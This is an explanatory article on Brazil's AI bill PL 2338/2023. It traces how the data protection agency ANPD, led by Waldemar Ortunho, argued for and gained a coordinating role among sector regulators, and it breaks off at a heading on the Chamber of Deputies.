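# Waldemar Ortunho, Brazil's data protection authority and the AI bill PL 2338/2023 in Congress

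## The bill, the ANPD and its first president

PL 2338/2023 is Brazil's general bill on artificial intelligence. The Senate approved it on 10 December 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies has been examining it since 2025. The bill raises the question of whether the ANPD, the country's data protection regulator, should coordinate the oversight of AI. The ANPD enforces the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law of 2018. It began as the National Data Protection Authority and later became the National Data Protection Agency, with the same initials. Waldemar Gonçalves Ortunho Júnior, who led it from November 2020 to November 2026, held that it was the natural AI authority.

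### The jurists' draft

At the start of 2022 the Senate had three AI bills before it, one of which, PL 21/2020, had already passed the Chamber. The Senate joined the three on 3 February. Two weeks later its president, Rodrigo Pacheco, set up a commission of jurists to write a single replacement. Senator Eduardo Gomes had suggested this, and he later became the bill's rapporteur, the legislator who writes the report and proposes the text for the vote. *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) describes hearings with more than seventy experts, 102 written submissions, and a study by Senate staff of AI rules in over thirty OECD countries. The jurists delivered a report and a draft on 6 December 2022, and Pacheco based the bill he filed in 2023 on them.

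Judge Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva of the Superior Court of Justice chaired the eighteen-member commission. Several members had a background in data protection. Laura Schertel Mendes, the commission's rapporteur, and the law professor Danilo Doneda had helped start the debate that led to the LGPD, and Miriam Wimmer was a director of the ANPD. Unsurprisingly, the draft is structured much like the LGPD, with rights for the people affected, impact assessments, a central authority and a scale of fines.

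The bill as filed sorts AI systems by use. Suppliers must assess a system's risk and keep a record of the assessment before putting it on the market. The bill bans a few uses as excessive risks: subliminal techniques that lead people to harm themselves, systems that exploit weaknesses of age or disability to the same end, and social scoring by the state that unfairly decides who gets services. Police could use continuous remote biometric identification in public places only under a specific federal law and with a judge's authorisation.

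Fourteen further uses count as high risk, including hiring, credit scoring, school admissions, medical diagnosis, border control and the work of the courts. Suppliers and operators of such systems would have to document them, test them, keep automatic logs and carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, which is a study of the system's possible harms and the steps taken against them. They would update the assessment throughout the system's life and publish its conclusions. They would also be liable for damage without proof of fault. For lower-risk systems, the law would presume fault unless the company disproved it.

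Most of these rules depend on the bill's "competent authority", which could overrule a supplier's own risk rating, order an impact assessment, receive reports of serious incidents and license regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products. It could suspend a system, or fine a company up to 2% of its Brazilian turnover, capped at R$50 million per infraction. It could also keep shaping the law after Congress passed it, by adding new uses to the banned and high-risk lists after consulting the public and any sector regulator concerned (an agency responsible for one industry, such as telecoms or medicines). Article 32 of Pacheco's text left the executive branch to designate the authority, and did not name the ANPD or any other body.

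### How the bill becomes law

Brazil's Congress has two houses, the Senate and the Chamber of Deputies. A bill that starts in the Senate goes to the Chamber for review once senators approve it. If the deputies approve it unchanged, it goes to the president. If they reject it, it is shelved. If they amend it, it returns to the Senate, which decides only on the amendments. The president then signs the text or vetoes it, in whole or in part, and Congress can override a veto with an absolute majority in each house.

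PL 2338/2023 is still before Congress. According to the Senado Federal's official record of the bill, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the Senate sent its approved text to the Chamber on 17 March 2025 for review under Article 65 of the Constitution. That text was a substitute that replaced all of Pacheco's original wording and gave the ANPD the coordinating role in a new national system of AI regulation.

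The Senate approved its own bill and, on the same day, archived PL 21/2020, the older bill from the Chamber. Using its own bill let the Senate keep the final decision on any changes the deputies might make. If it had amended PL 21/2020 instead, the bill would have returned to the Chamber for the final decision.

### Reserved initiative and the veto of 2018

Article 61 of the Constitution allows only the president to propose laws on certain subjects, a rule lawyers call reserved initiative. The Senate study *Limites da iniciativa parlamentar sobre políticas públicas* quotes the clause that matters for regulators, which covers the "creation and abolition of ministries and bodies of the public administration". A law that breaks the rule is defective from the start, no matter how large a majority supports it.

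The rule affected the ANPD's own creation. Articles 55 to 59 of the LGPD, as Congress passed it in 2018, would have created a data protection authority tied to the Ministry of Justice but legally separate from it. President Michel Temer vetoed those articles when he signed the law that August. JOTA's *PLC 53/18* (2018), a copy published by the legal news site, gives the stated reasons in a single sentence, which says the articles' legislative process was unconstitutional because they violated Article 61 of the Constitution, together with a provision of Article 37 on how the state creates such bodies. The copy lists seven ministries and agencies, including the Central Bank, that supported the objection.

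The veto left Brazil's data protection law without an authority to enforce it. Global Voices interviewed Bia Barbosa, an activist with the Net Rights Coalition of civil society organisations, for *Will Brazil's forthcoming data protection law actually protect peoples’ privacy rights?* (2018). Barbosa listed the veto first among the law's problems because it removed both the independent authority and the council that would have given outside groups a voice in the authority's work.

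Temer filled the gap in the last days of 2018 with a provisional measure, a presidential act that has the force of law immediately but lapses unless Congress approves it within a few months. Because it came from the president, the measure met the requirement of Article 61, but it created a weaker body. *Medida Provisória nº 869, de 2018* (Nazareno and Pinheiro, 2019), a note by two of the Chamber's legislative consultants, compares the measure with the vetoed articles. Congress had wanted an *autarquia*, a public body with its own legal personality. The measure put the ANPD inside the Presidency of the Republic, "without an increase in spending", and staffed it with posts from elsewhere in the executive. It left out the powers to carry out audits and collect its own revenue.

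Legislators responded with 176 amendments. At least three would have restored the *autarquia*, and Pacheco filed one on the make-up of the advisory council. The amended version that Congress approved did not include the separate status. It became *Lei nº 13.853, de 8 de julho de 2019*, and the ANPD remained part of the Presidency.

Estela Aranha, a member of the jurists' commission and by then the Justice Ministry's special adviser on digital rights, discussed this episode at a Senate hearing on 16 August 2023, when the AI bill was in its first months in the Senate. She said that the veto had been necessary because of a defect of initiative, and that Congress reaffirmed the importance of the subject when it approved the measure creating the ANPD (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2023, verbatim transcript).

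Article 32 of the AI bill seems less open to the objection of 2018, because it lets the executive choose the authority, so Congress does not create one. The jurists may have chosen the wording for that reason, having lived through the veto, but this is a guess. A bill that names an existing agency and gives it new duties is harder to defend. The clause now refers to creating and abolishing bodies, but a common reading extends it to laws that set a body's duties. On that reading, a senator's bill could not simply assign AI to the ANPD.

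### What the ANPD does

Under the LGPD, the ANPD writes the detailed rules on personal data, interprets the law, takes complaints, demands information from companies and public bodies, and inspects them. Only the ANPD may impose the law's penalties. It also publishes studies, runs public consultations and deals with its counterparts abroad. A council of 23 members from government, business, universities and civil society advises it.

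Article 20 of the LGPD already applies to AI when a computer makes a decision from personal data without human involvement, such as refusing a loan. The affected person can ask for a review and for an explanation of the criteria. If the company withholds the explanation as a trade secret, the ANPD may audit the system for discrimination. The ANPD therefore had some authority over algorithmic decisions before PL 2338/2023 was filed, but only where personal data are involved.

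As Congress first passed it, Article 20 entitled people to have automated decisions reviewed by a human being. The provisional measure kept the right to a review but deleted the requirement that a human conduct it, as Nazareno and Pinheiro note. Deputy Orlando Silva, rapporteur of the joint committee on the measure and author of *Parecer sobre a Medida Provisória nº 869*, had filed an amendment to restore the requirement, and Congress restored it. President Jair Bolsonaro, who had taken office in January 2019, then vetoed the paragraph in the Presidência da República's *Mensagem nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019), on the advice of two ministries, the comptroller general, and the Central Bank. A company may therefore use another automated decision to review the first. Pacheco's AI bill would let people ask for human intervention in decisions with significant effects, unless the company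 proved it impossible.

### A small start

The ANPD opened in November 2020 with 36 posts and no budget of its own, more than two years after Temer signed the LGPD, the law it was to enforce. It borrowed most of its staff. Ortunho told the August 2023 hearing that the agency had requisitioned highly qualified people from other parts of government, some of whom had never worked on data protection, and trained them on arrival. Because of the pandemic, Congress let the law take effect but postponed the penalties, which gave the agency a little more time.

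The ANPD became a special *autarquia* in late 2022, roughly the status Congress had voted for four years earlier. At the hearing, Ortunho said the agency had been free in its technical work and its decisions from the beginning, but needed the new status to have independence over its budget. He described it as now a body of the state and no longer of the government. He also said the job was unfinished, because the agency still had no internal audit unit and its plan to recruit permanent staff by public examination was still with the Ministry of Justice.

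The ANPD's staff grew from 50 in 2021 to 412 in October 2026, according to *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD* (Queiroz, 2026), a critical account on the news site Capital Digital. Of those 412, 188 were on loan from other public bodies and 171 were temporary.

### Waldemar Ortunho

Ortunho is a colonel in the army reserve and an engineer. According to the official biography in the Senate committee report on his nomination, Gurgacz's *Parecer (SF) Nº 13, de 2020* (2020), he graduated as an officer from the Agulhas Negras military academy in 1979 and as an electronic engineer from the Military Institute of Engineering in 1988, and later took postgraduate courses in electrical engineering and pedagogy. The report also lists forty years in telecommunications, broadcasting and computing in the ministries of Defence and Communications, and more than fifteen years of university teaching. His army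 posts included chief of the Army Telecommunications Center, according to *Waldemar Goncalves Ortunho Júnior*, a profile by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

He also worked on civilian and defence projects in the 2010s. A speaker's biography on the conference site Grenadine lists him as telecommunications coordinator for FIFA's local organising committee and as an adviser on SISFRON, the army's border surveillance system. He became president of Telebras, the state telecommunications company, in January 2019, the month Bolsonaro took office. The Senate report mentions no previous work on data protection.

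Bolsonaro nominated Ortunho on 15 October 2020, in the Presidência da República's *Mensagem (SF) n° 72, de 2020* (2020). The Senate's infrastructure committee questioned him four days later and approved him by 13 votes to 1 in a secret ballot, in which Pacheco and Gomes took part. The full Senate confirmed him by 39 to 5 with one abstention, by the count of the software industry association ABES.

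The criticism was of the board as a whole. Three of Bolsonaro's five nominees had military backgrounds, as Congresso em Foco, a news site that covers Congress, reported at the time. The other two besides Ortunho were Arthur Pereira Sabbat, a colonel who ran information security at the president's security office, and Joacil Basilio Rael, an engineer who had attended the military academy around the same time as Bolsonaro. Congresso em Foco also reported that senators including Carlos Viana defended the choice. Queiroz in 2026 still called Ortunho a controversial figure, mainly because soldiers made up so much of a body meant to protect fundamental rights. The worry had more force in 2020 than it would have later, because the ANPD has to police the government's own use of personal data and was then part of the president's office.

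Directors of the ANPD normally serve four years, but the law staggered the first board's terms from two years to six so that the seats would not all fall vacant together. Ortunho received the longest term. The president cannot dismiss directors at will, and they leave early only through resignation, a final court conviction or a disciplinary proceeding. Ortunho therefore stayed on when Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva succeeded Bolsonaro in January 2023. The AI bill reached the Senate a few months later.

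## The ANPD's case for becoming the AI regulator

Pacheco filed the bill on 3 May 2023, and the ANPD published its position on 6 July. Over the next year the agency's officials made its case in papers and at Senate hearings, while Ortunho gave a shorter, blunter version in three speeches in Congress. The agency argued that the AI systems that most affect people's lives use personal data, which it already regulates. It also argued that the bill's rights and duties overlap with those in the LGPD, so a second authority would rule on many of the same questions, perhaps differently. In its view, having one body interpret both laws would avoid that, and the ANPD could start sooner than a new agency.

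### How much of AI is personal data

*Análise preliminar pela Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD)* (Machado, Anjos and colleagues, 2023) set out the agency's first position on the bill. The seven officials noted that many high-risk systems, such as those used in credit, hiring, policing and health, learn from large sets of personal data and make decisions about individuals. They also looked at the criteria by which the future authority would add new uses to the bill's lists. Two of these criteria mention personal data outright, including one on how easily someone could identify the people in the data.

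One of the seven, Lucas Borges de Carvalho, made the argument to the CTIA, the temporary committee that the Senate created in August 2023 to examine the AI bills. According to the Senado Federal's transcript of 19 October, he said that a good part of the bill's high-risk uses involve personal data, such as those in employment, border control and health. He added that the line between personal and other data is fluid, because a system can reveal something about a person by combining data that name nobody.

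The list of high-risk uses mostly supports his point. Gomes, the rapporteur, included fourteen in his draft of April 2024, and *PL 2338* (2024), a set of amendments proposed by the ANPD, reproduces them. All but two would normally need data about identifiable people. The exceptions are self-driving vehicles and the safety devices that help run traffic control, water and electricity networks. A car's cameras may film passers-by, but the main danger is a crash, and a fault that cuts off a city's power need not involve anyone's personal data.

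ANPD director Miriam Wimmer acknowledged to the CTIA on 24 October 2023 that AI security incidents need not relate to individuals, while those under the LGPD concern personal data (Senado Federal transcript). Senator Marcos Pontes, the CTIA's vice-chair, made a similar point in May 2024 with Ortunho present, saying that AI learns from data of every kind.

A harder problem is that a system can use personal data and still do harm that has little to do with data protection. Just before Carvalho spoke, Fernando Malerbi of the Brazilian Diabetes Society described software that screens diabetic patients for eye disease. The LGPD applies because the software processes health data. But if it misses the disease, the patient may go blind. Malerbi proposed testing such tools on populations other than the one their makers used. The ANPD's knowledge of privacy law would not help much with that medical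 question. The use of personal data gives the ANPD a role in most high-risk cases, but it doesn't show that the agency should coordinate all of them.

In May 2024 the agency asked Gomes to drop identifiability from the high-risk criteria, arguing that it does not in itself mean a serious impact on fundamental rights. That was probably right, but the agency was also giving up a criterion that its officials had cited ten months earlier as a sign of how closely the bill and data protection were connected.

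### Two laws on the same decision

The AI bill and the LGPD both let people challenge automated decisions, but on different terms. Article 20 of the LGPD covers any fully automated decision that affects a person's interests. The bill as filed required the decision to have relevant legal effects or a significant impact, and did not mention Article 20. Machado and colleagues thought this would leave people and companies unsure which test applied.

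The officials found other overlaps between the bill and the LGPD. A company using facial recognition would have to write an algorithmic impact assessment under the bill and a data protection impact report under the LGPD. It would also have to report serious incidents under both laws, which set the same maximum fine. The officials warned that two regulators might both write rules on the same right, or punish a company twice for the same conduct and end up in court.

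The ANPD asked senators to reconcile the two texts and make it the key authority on AI. It also wanted a prominent role in any regulatory sandbox that used personal data, like the role the draft European AI Act gave data protection authorities. It cited a joint opinion by two European data protection bodies, which had recommended data protection authorities as AI supervisors. The opinion is weak evidence because those bodies had an obvious interest in the answer.

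Ortunho put the point more simply to the Senate's infrastructure committee on 17 October 2023. In the Senado Federal's transcript, he calls the ANPD the "natural authority" to take on AI. He said that automated decisions were already part of its work and that another authority with so much overlap could cause unwanted conflicts. Few senators heard him, because most were busy with the final report of the inquiry into the attacks of 8 January. The only questions came from the chair and from members of the public who wrote in.

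Congress could have dealt with the overlap without making the ANPD the AI regulator. Under the LGPD, the agency's powers over personal data already prevail over those of other public bodies, and the AI bill could have repeated that rule. Machado and colleagues wrote that if Congress chose another authority, that authority would have to work in line with the ANPD.

Ortunho's speech also gave an example of cooperation between bodies with overlapping responsibilities. When WhatsApp and Facebook announced in 2021 that they would share data, the ANPD brought in the consumer protection secretariat, federal prosecutors and the competition authority. He said Facebook then changed its platform internationally to meet one of Brazil's transparency demands, and that each of the four bodies continued with its own part of the case.

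### A central regulator

The July 2023 paper said little about how the ANPD would work with other regulators. Technical Note 16/2023, dated 17 October, proposed an arrangement. Allevato (2024), in *ANPD's Compiled Technical Notes In 2023*, lists its four parts:

- a central regulator, which would be the ANPD
- the executive branch, which would make policy for the development of AI
- the sector regulators, acting in coordination with the centre
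- an advisory council, through which the public would take part in the decisions of the other three.

Wimmer presented the note to the CTIA a week later. She wanted the executive to take charge of the national AI strategy, a task the bill had partly left to the authority. The authority would interpret the law and carry out the policy. Sector regulators could still write AI rules for their own industries within the general guidelines, and would meet in a permanent forum to settle differences. According to the Senado Federal transcript, she called it a mistake to treat centralised and decentralised regulation as opposites, because no new body could replace the sector regulators' knowledge. She said the ANPD had worked this way for almost three years, applying one law to every industry and nearly all of government. The ANPD (2023) mentioned its proposed model again in November, in slides on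 why it was studying an AI sandbox.

This is probably the ANPD's best argument, since few other Brazilian regulators had tried to apply a single law across the whole economy. But a forum cannot stop two regulators from interpreting the law differently. To prevent that, one regulator needs the final say, which the ANPD requested in May 2024.

By then Gomes had published his April draft, which placed a coordinating authority, to be chosen by the executive, at the head of a National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA). The ANPD welcomed this "hybrid" design, called itself the most suitable coordinator and proposed changes throughout the text. The main ones were these:

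| Subject | What the ANPD wanted | Its reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independence | Fixed terms for the authority's directors and no ministry above it | The authority would also regulate the public sector |
| Penalties | Only the coordinating authority imposes them, after hearing the sector regulator in serious cases | Consistency with the LGPD's enforcement rules |
| Interpretation | The coordinating authority has the final say within the administration | A citizen's rights should not change from one industry to the next |
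| High-risk uses | General criteria replace the list of fourteen, and regulations can add lists later | Abstract examples might contradict the criteria |
| General-purpose AI | One definition replaces three, including those of "foundation models" and "generative AI" | Terms tied to today's technology would date |
| Human review | People can again ask for human intervention or review, as in Pacheco's text | Human "supervision" is a duty of governance, not a right |
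| Choice of authority | The executive decides within 180 days of the law's publication | The law should not take full effect with no authority in place |

Some of this is careful drafting that any coordinator would need, but the changes to the authority's powers go further. Gomes had given the coordinator full power to make rules and impose penalties only where an industry had no regulator of its own. The ANPD thought the line between full and partial powers would be hard to draw, so it proposed replacing that limit with a duty to consult the sector regulators.

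Its wording would also have made the coordinator's powers over AI systems prevail over the related powers of other public bodies. The ANPD took this rule from the LGPD, where it covers only personal data. Extending it to AI systems in general could have let the ANPD overrule the Central Bank on a bank's software. That would have prevented contradictory rulings but given the final decision to the body that knows less about banks.

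Ortunho described a milder arrangement on 21 May 2024, at a seminar in Congress on data and AI in Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. According to the Senado Federal's transcript, he said the ANPD would be the centraliser but "not the only agency" dealing with AI, and would work with the sector agencies in a forum. He also said the final report on the bill had named the ANPD for the role, which went slightly further than the text. Carlos Viana, who chaired the CTIA, had told the same audience that the executive would designate the authority and that the ANPD was a suggestion.

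### An existing agency with 119 people

On 16 August 2023, at the Senate hearing for the LGPD's fifth anniversary, Ortunho said that creating an authority for each new technology or business model would lead to conflicts. He said the ANPD still felt "in our own flesh" what it meant to build an authority from nothing. He was more tentative about the ANPD's suitability than he would be in October. According to the Senado Federal's transcript, he said the agency's expertise made it "in some way" a candidate for new duties, and that any extra duty would require more staff and a larger budget.

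In May 2024 Ortunho told the Mercosur seminar that any agency that took on AI would need more people and money, so the ANPD's need for them was no reason to create another authority. This argument seems fair, though limited. Pontes agreed, and said the CTIA had immediately ruled out a dedicated AI agency because, by the same logic, Brazil would soon have one for 4K television. He thought the ANPD had the tools to coordinate if it got a better budget and more staff.

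Ortunho's claim that an existing body can move faster depends on that body having staff to spare, and his own figures suggest the ANPD had few. In October 2023 it had 119 staff on loan from other public bodies. The British regulator, he said, had more than 900 for a population of 70 million. Brazil has about three times as many people, so the British office had more than twenty times the staff per inhabitant, although it also handles freedom of information. The ANPD had no senior posts to help it keep the people it trained, and at the time of the hearing it was losing its communications adviser and one of its enforcement coordinators.

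Enforcement was the most thinly staffed area, with four people monitoring compliance, three or four working on penalties and another four handling security incidents. Ortunho reported 2,647 petitions and complaints and 730 notices of data incidents, against 13 inspections under way and nine penalty cases. In August he had said that finishing one inspection a month was not good enough. Rule-making was also slow. Each new rule took six to twelve months, and he thought all 65 articles of the LGPD needed rules. A recruitment round for 215 temporary staff, on contracts of up to five years, was meant to ease the shortage.

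Estela Aranha, who now sat on the UN's advisory body on AI, wanted the ANPD to coordinate, but she told the Mercosur seminar that she meant a transformed ANPD and "obviously" not the present one, which already could not cope (Senado Federal transcript). Wimmer and Carvalho had also tied the role to a stronger agency. The ANPD was therefore asking Congress to choose it based on what it could become, and the posts and money for that depended largely on the government.

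### The Meta order

On 2 July 2024, six weeks after the seminar, the ANPD used its existing powers to order Meta to stop training generative AI on what Brazilians posted on its services. Meta had changed its privacy policy on 26 June to allow this training. The ANPD set a fine of R$50,000 for each day the company failed to comply. It objected to the legal basis Meta relied on, the unclear information, the obstacles users faced in refusing, and the use of children's data without enough protection.

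The order supports the ANPD's case in one respect, because it shows that a small agency using only the LGPD stopped one of the world's largest companies within a week from training AI on Brazilians' data. But the ANPD had that power because the dispute was about personal data, and it would have kept it whichever body Congress chose to regulate AI. An AI regulator would also have to judge whether a finished model was accurate or safe, which the ANPD did not have to do in this dispute. The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users, make it easier to object and leave out the data of under-18s.

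## The Senate's settlement: the ANPD as coordinator among sector regulators

In June 2024, the month before the ANPD issued its order against Meta, Gomes named the agency in the AI bill as coordinator of the SIA, the planned national system of AI regulation. By December he had moved several of the coordinator's powers to the sector regulators. The ANPD got the post it wanted, but little of the authority it had requested over other regulators.

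### How the ANPD entered the text

In May 2024 the bill still left the executive to choose the authority, and Gomes (2024) kept this arrangement in *Parecer*, his report of 7 June. Article 40 of his draft puts an authority "to be designated by the federal executive" at the head of the SIA. Gomes thanks about thirty organisations for their help, including the ANPD, the telecoms regulator Anatel and the competition authority CADE.

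Eleven days later Gomes presented a new draft that named the ANPD as coordinator and gave it the power to impose penalties, according to *Brazil* (2024), a notice from the legal news service DataGuidance. The law would no longer depend on a later choice by the government, but the bill now faced the objection of reserved initiative, which holds that only the president may give duties to an executive body. Gomes's 7 June report had called the bills formally constitutional because informatics falls within the powers of the Union and of Congress, but that reasoning doesn't answer the objection.

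Gomes, in *Complementação de Voto*, presented another full text on 3 December 2024, two days before his final version for the committee. The ANPD was still the coordinator, but the job had changed since 7 June:

| Subject | 7 June 2024 | 3 December 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinator | A body the executive would choose | The ANPD |
| Penalties | The coordinator applies them | The penalties article names no authority, and sector regulators can punish in their own fields |
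| Disputes within the SIA | A federal mediation chamber resolves them | No such clause in the chapter on supervision |
| Serious incidents | The coordinator sets the reporting deadline and judges how serious they are | The sector regulator does both |
| Sector regulators' draft rules | The coordinator may comment, without binding effect | No such clause in the chapter on supervision |
| Settlements with companies | The coordinator may sign them alone | The coordinator signs jointly with sector regulators, which may also sign alone |

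The June draft was inconsistent, since another of its articles already let sector regulators punish companies in their own fields. Even so, every change in the table except the one in the first row weakened the coordinator or removed a way of settling disputes.

The December text also leaves out most of what the ANPD requested in May. The agency would not be the only body to impose penalties, and it would not have the final say on what the law means. Its powers over AI would not prevail over those of other public bodies, because the definition of the SIA rules out any hierarchy among the regulators. Gomes kept the limit the agency most wanted to remove, which gives it full powers only where an industry has no regulator. He also kept the list of high-risk uses, which the ANPD wanted to replace with general criteria, but he treated it as a list of examples that regulators could extend.

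The agency got more of what it wanted on smaller points. The separate definition of "foundation models" is gone, though "generative AI" still has its own. People affected by high-risk systems can ask for human review of a decision. Two other requests, for a deadline for choosing the authority and for fixed terms for its directors, mattered less once the bill named the ANPD, whose directors already have fixed terms under the LGPD. Overall, the result is closer to what Ortunho described at the Mercosur seminar, a coordinator working alongside other agencies, than to the wording his agency had sent to Gomes two weeks earlier.

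### The case for the sector regulators

Article 8 of PL 21/2020, the older bill from the Chamber, instead left AI rules to sector bodies with technical competence in the subject. The argument for this is strong where such a body exists. Anvisa already judges whether medical devices are safe, and the Central Bank already supervises lending. For them, AI is one more component in products they know, and its danger depends mostly on the product. A central authority would either repeat their work or overrule them with less knowledge, and companies would have to follow two sets of rules. The ANPD was especially open to this criticism because it specialised in privacy and had been short of staff even for that.

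Several senators turned parts of this argument into amendments. Mecias de Jesus proposed that sector regulators carry out the impact analysis that would decide which AI counted as high risk, according to an earlier version of Gomes's report published by the Senado Federal. Gomes rejected the amendment. Mecias and Carlos Portinho also tried to delete both provisions that give the ANPD full powers where no sector regulator exists. They argued that the provisions overlapped and concentrated too much power in one body. Marcos Rogério proposed deleting one of the provisions, Article 47.

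Portinho and Mecias were right that Articles 46 and 47 overlap, since both grant the same power in almost the same words. But deleting both would have left activities such as recruitment with no AI regulator. Gomes recorded the amendments as partly accepted, kept both provisions and explained that they filled a gap. That seems the right answer to the argument from expertise, which is weak where no expert regulator exists. It does not address the worry about the ANPD's size, which is most serious in those areas.

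Senators also disagreed over the power to add new uses to the high-risk list. Viana, the committee's chair, had proposed in December 2023 to take this power away from the central authority. Gomes refused, because new applications appear faster than Congress can legislate. He later accepted part of an amendment by Mecias that strengthened the regulators' duty to justify each addition.

Business groups wanted a place in the SIA, and Senator Laércio Oliveira proposed giving employers' confederations three seats to bring in market experience. Gomes rejected the idea because the SIA coordinates public bodies and does not represent interests.

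The ANPD and Estela Aranha had both argued for a strong coordinator, Aranha on condition that the agency grew. Digital rights groups backed Gomes's text as a whole. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) supported the version of 28 November as a balance between innovation and rights, despite what the group saw as setbacks for workers, and called the pressure from industry extremely worrying. This is only weak evidence of support for a central regulator, because the group was endorsing a whole bill that it feared industry would dilute.

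### The system article by article

The description below follows the 3 December text. Gomes's final committee version, two days later, changed the provisions on information and free expression, and the full Senate reworded Article 44, so some article numbers may differ in the version sent to the Chamber.

Article 45 creates the SIA with four parts:

- the ANPD, as coordinator
- the sector regulators
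- a Permanent Council for AI Regulatory Cooperation, known as CRIA
- a committee of experts and scientists, known as CECIA.

The executive would decide by decree which bodies belong to the last three, so it would have a good deal of influence over how the system worked in practice, even though Congress had chosen the coordinator.

Under Article 46 the ANPD would represent Brazil in international AI bodies and issue general rules on AI, while the sector regulators would write the specific ones. Together with the other members, it would make binding rules on three subjects: what companies must publish about their use of AI, how they carry out impact assessments and how they report serious incidents. It could also sign agreements with other regulators on who does what. When a sector regulator ran a sandbox, the ANPD would receive notice and could comment.

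Article 47 makes the ANPD the "residual regulator", which would write the rules, inspect companies and punish them in economic activities without a regulator of their own. Article 48 gives the sector regulators the same kinds of power within their existing legal remits, as long as they follow the ANPD's general rules. Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news site, described the ANPD's role as residual and said the sector agencies would be the main regulators. That is fair for enforcement but understates the ANPD's power to make rules that the other agencies would have to follow.

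The ANPD would also have some powers across every industry. Under Article 49 it could audit high-risk systems or order others to audit them, and it could ask public bodies for details of the AI they use. Under Article 51 it could investigate jointly with a sector regulator. Under Article 44 it would run a public database of high-risk systems that includes the public parts of their impact assessments.

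The articles are weakest on disagreements between regulators. CRIA, the permanent forum for cooperation that the ANPD would coordinate, cannot decide disputes. Its listed tasks are to suggest actions, prepare studies, hold public debates and spread knowledge about AI. If the Central Bank and the ANPD interpreted the same duty differently, they would have to reach an agreement or, presumably, go to the government's general mediation channels or the courts. The ANPD had been warning of contradictory rulings since 2023, and the December text makes them less likely but provides no way to resolve them. CECIA would not resolve them either, because Article 54 gives it the role of providing scientific and technical guidance and leaves the details to later regulation.

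Under Article 50, fines can reach R$50 million per infraction, and for companies the article also mentions 2% of the group's gross turnover in Brazil. A stray "or" between the two figures leaves some doubt about how they combine, though the words "limited, in total" suggest that R$50 million is still the cap, as in Pacheco's bill. Regulators could also issue a warning, publicise the infraction, exclude a company from sandboxes for up to five years, forbid it to process certain databases, or suspend a system temporarily or permanently. A company that developed, supplied or used a banned system would face at least a fine and the suspension of its activities. Public bodies would face the same penalties as companies, except fines.

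The ANPD keeps an advantage over the sector regulators because it would write the procedure and criteria for penalties under the law, after a public consultation. It is also the only authority Article 50 mentions for urgent measures, such as a daily fine, before a case ends.

### A hospital and a hiring tool

Suppose a hospital uses software to look for tumours in scans, and a shop chain uses software to rank job applicants. Campos Thomaz's *Projeto de lei sobre inteligência artificial no Brasil* (2023), a law firm's memorandum, noted that both uses were on Pacheco's high-risk list. The example assumes that both keep that rating.

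Anvisa would regulate the hospital's software and could write specific rules for diagnostic AI within the ANPD's general ones. If the software began to miss tumours, the company responsible would report the incident to Anvisa under Article 42. Anvisa would judge how serious it was and could order a correction or punish the company. The ANPD would set the rules for the impact assessment, could audit the system and could join an investigation. It would still enforce the LGPD, so it would handle any theft of the patients' scans.

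The shop chain's hiring tool has no sector regulator, so under Article 47 the ANPD would do all of this work. A rejected applicant could ask for an explanation, contest the result and request human review. It is less clear who would receive incident reports, because Article 42 mentions only the sector regulator. The ANPD would presumably receive them in its residual role.

If a bank used the same hiring tool, it would be harder to tell whether the Central Bank or the ANPD was responsible. Article 47 applies to economic activities without a regulator, and banking has one. But Article 48 covers only AI within a regulator's legal remit, and the Central Bank's remit does not include recruitment. The two regulators could settle this in an agreement under Article 46, but Congress could have avoided the problem by defining the ANPD's residual role by how the system is used instead of by the company's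 line of business.

When the committee met on 5 December, Senator Humberto Costa warned that an algorithm could hire only white applicants or dismiss workers over the smallest slip, according to the Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024). He and Rogério Carvalho had proposed adding human review of automated dismissals and disciplinary penalties to the bill's guidelines on work. Gomes rejected this because he considered those guidelines a minimum for the executive to develop. Workers' right to human review would therefore depend on whether the software was rated high-risk.

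### The votes of December 2024

The committee took six months to vote on Gomes's report. It cancelled its meeting of 12 June 2024, and on 18 June two senators asked for more time to study the new draft. After three days of hearings with companies, unions, researchers and artists, Gomes revised the text on 4 July. Marcos Rogério then asked the committee to postpone the debate and the vote, and on 9 July it postponed the bill again, according to the Senate's record of Pacheco's bill. Brasil de Fato blamed lobbying by technology companies and the national industry confederation (CNI), as well as resistance from the right, for the failure of an attempted vote.

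Gomes presented his next version on 28 November and another on 3 December. By then the main obstacle was online speech. In the 3 December text he removed the AI systems of internet platforms from the high-risk list because he thought the category too vague, but he kept risks to the integrity of information, free expression and the democratic process as grounds for adding new high-risk uses. His final version, two days later, removed those grounds too. It also dropped Article 31, which linked generative AI to the integrity of information, and added Article 77 to prevent the law from being interpreted as restricting free expression. It kept the duty to report serious incidents that affect information or the democratic process.

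These removals affected the ANPD, even though the argument was about speech. Social networks had no sector regulator, so the ANPD would probably have supervised their AI under Article 47, and a high-risk rating would have exposed them to its audits. Marcos Rogério proposed an amendment to delete both the speech provisions and Article 47. He told the committee that nobody could say who would decide which information was reliable, and he warned of a "ministry of truth". He won on the speech provisions, but Article 47 survived, so the ANPD kept its residual role without what might have been the most contentious part of it.

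The committee approved the text on 5 December in a symbolic vote, in which the chair declares the result without recording how each senator voted. Gomes thanked supporters as different as the banking federation Febraban, the São Paulo industry federation Fiesp and the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede. He said the CNI had also indicated that it agreed with the text and had made recommendations. Eight senators spoke in the debate, mostly about copyright, false information, work and free expression. None mentioned the ANPD, so the vote is weak evidence that senators had considered and settled the choice of regulator.

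The full Senate approved the bill on 10 December, again in a symbolic vote. Gomes rejected all the remaining plenary amendments, and the parties, including the governing Workers' Party and Gomes's own Liberal Party, withdrew their requests for separate votes. The Senate's record lists four senators against: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs* named only the first three.

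The Senate sent the text to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. Gomes had told the committee in December that the vote was a first step, which would be followed by a debate among the deputies and another round in the Senate.

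## The Chamber of Deputies and the dispute over the ANPD's role

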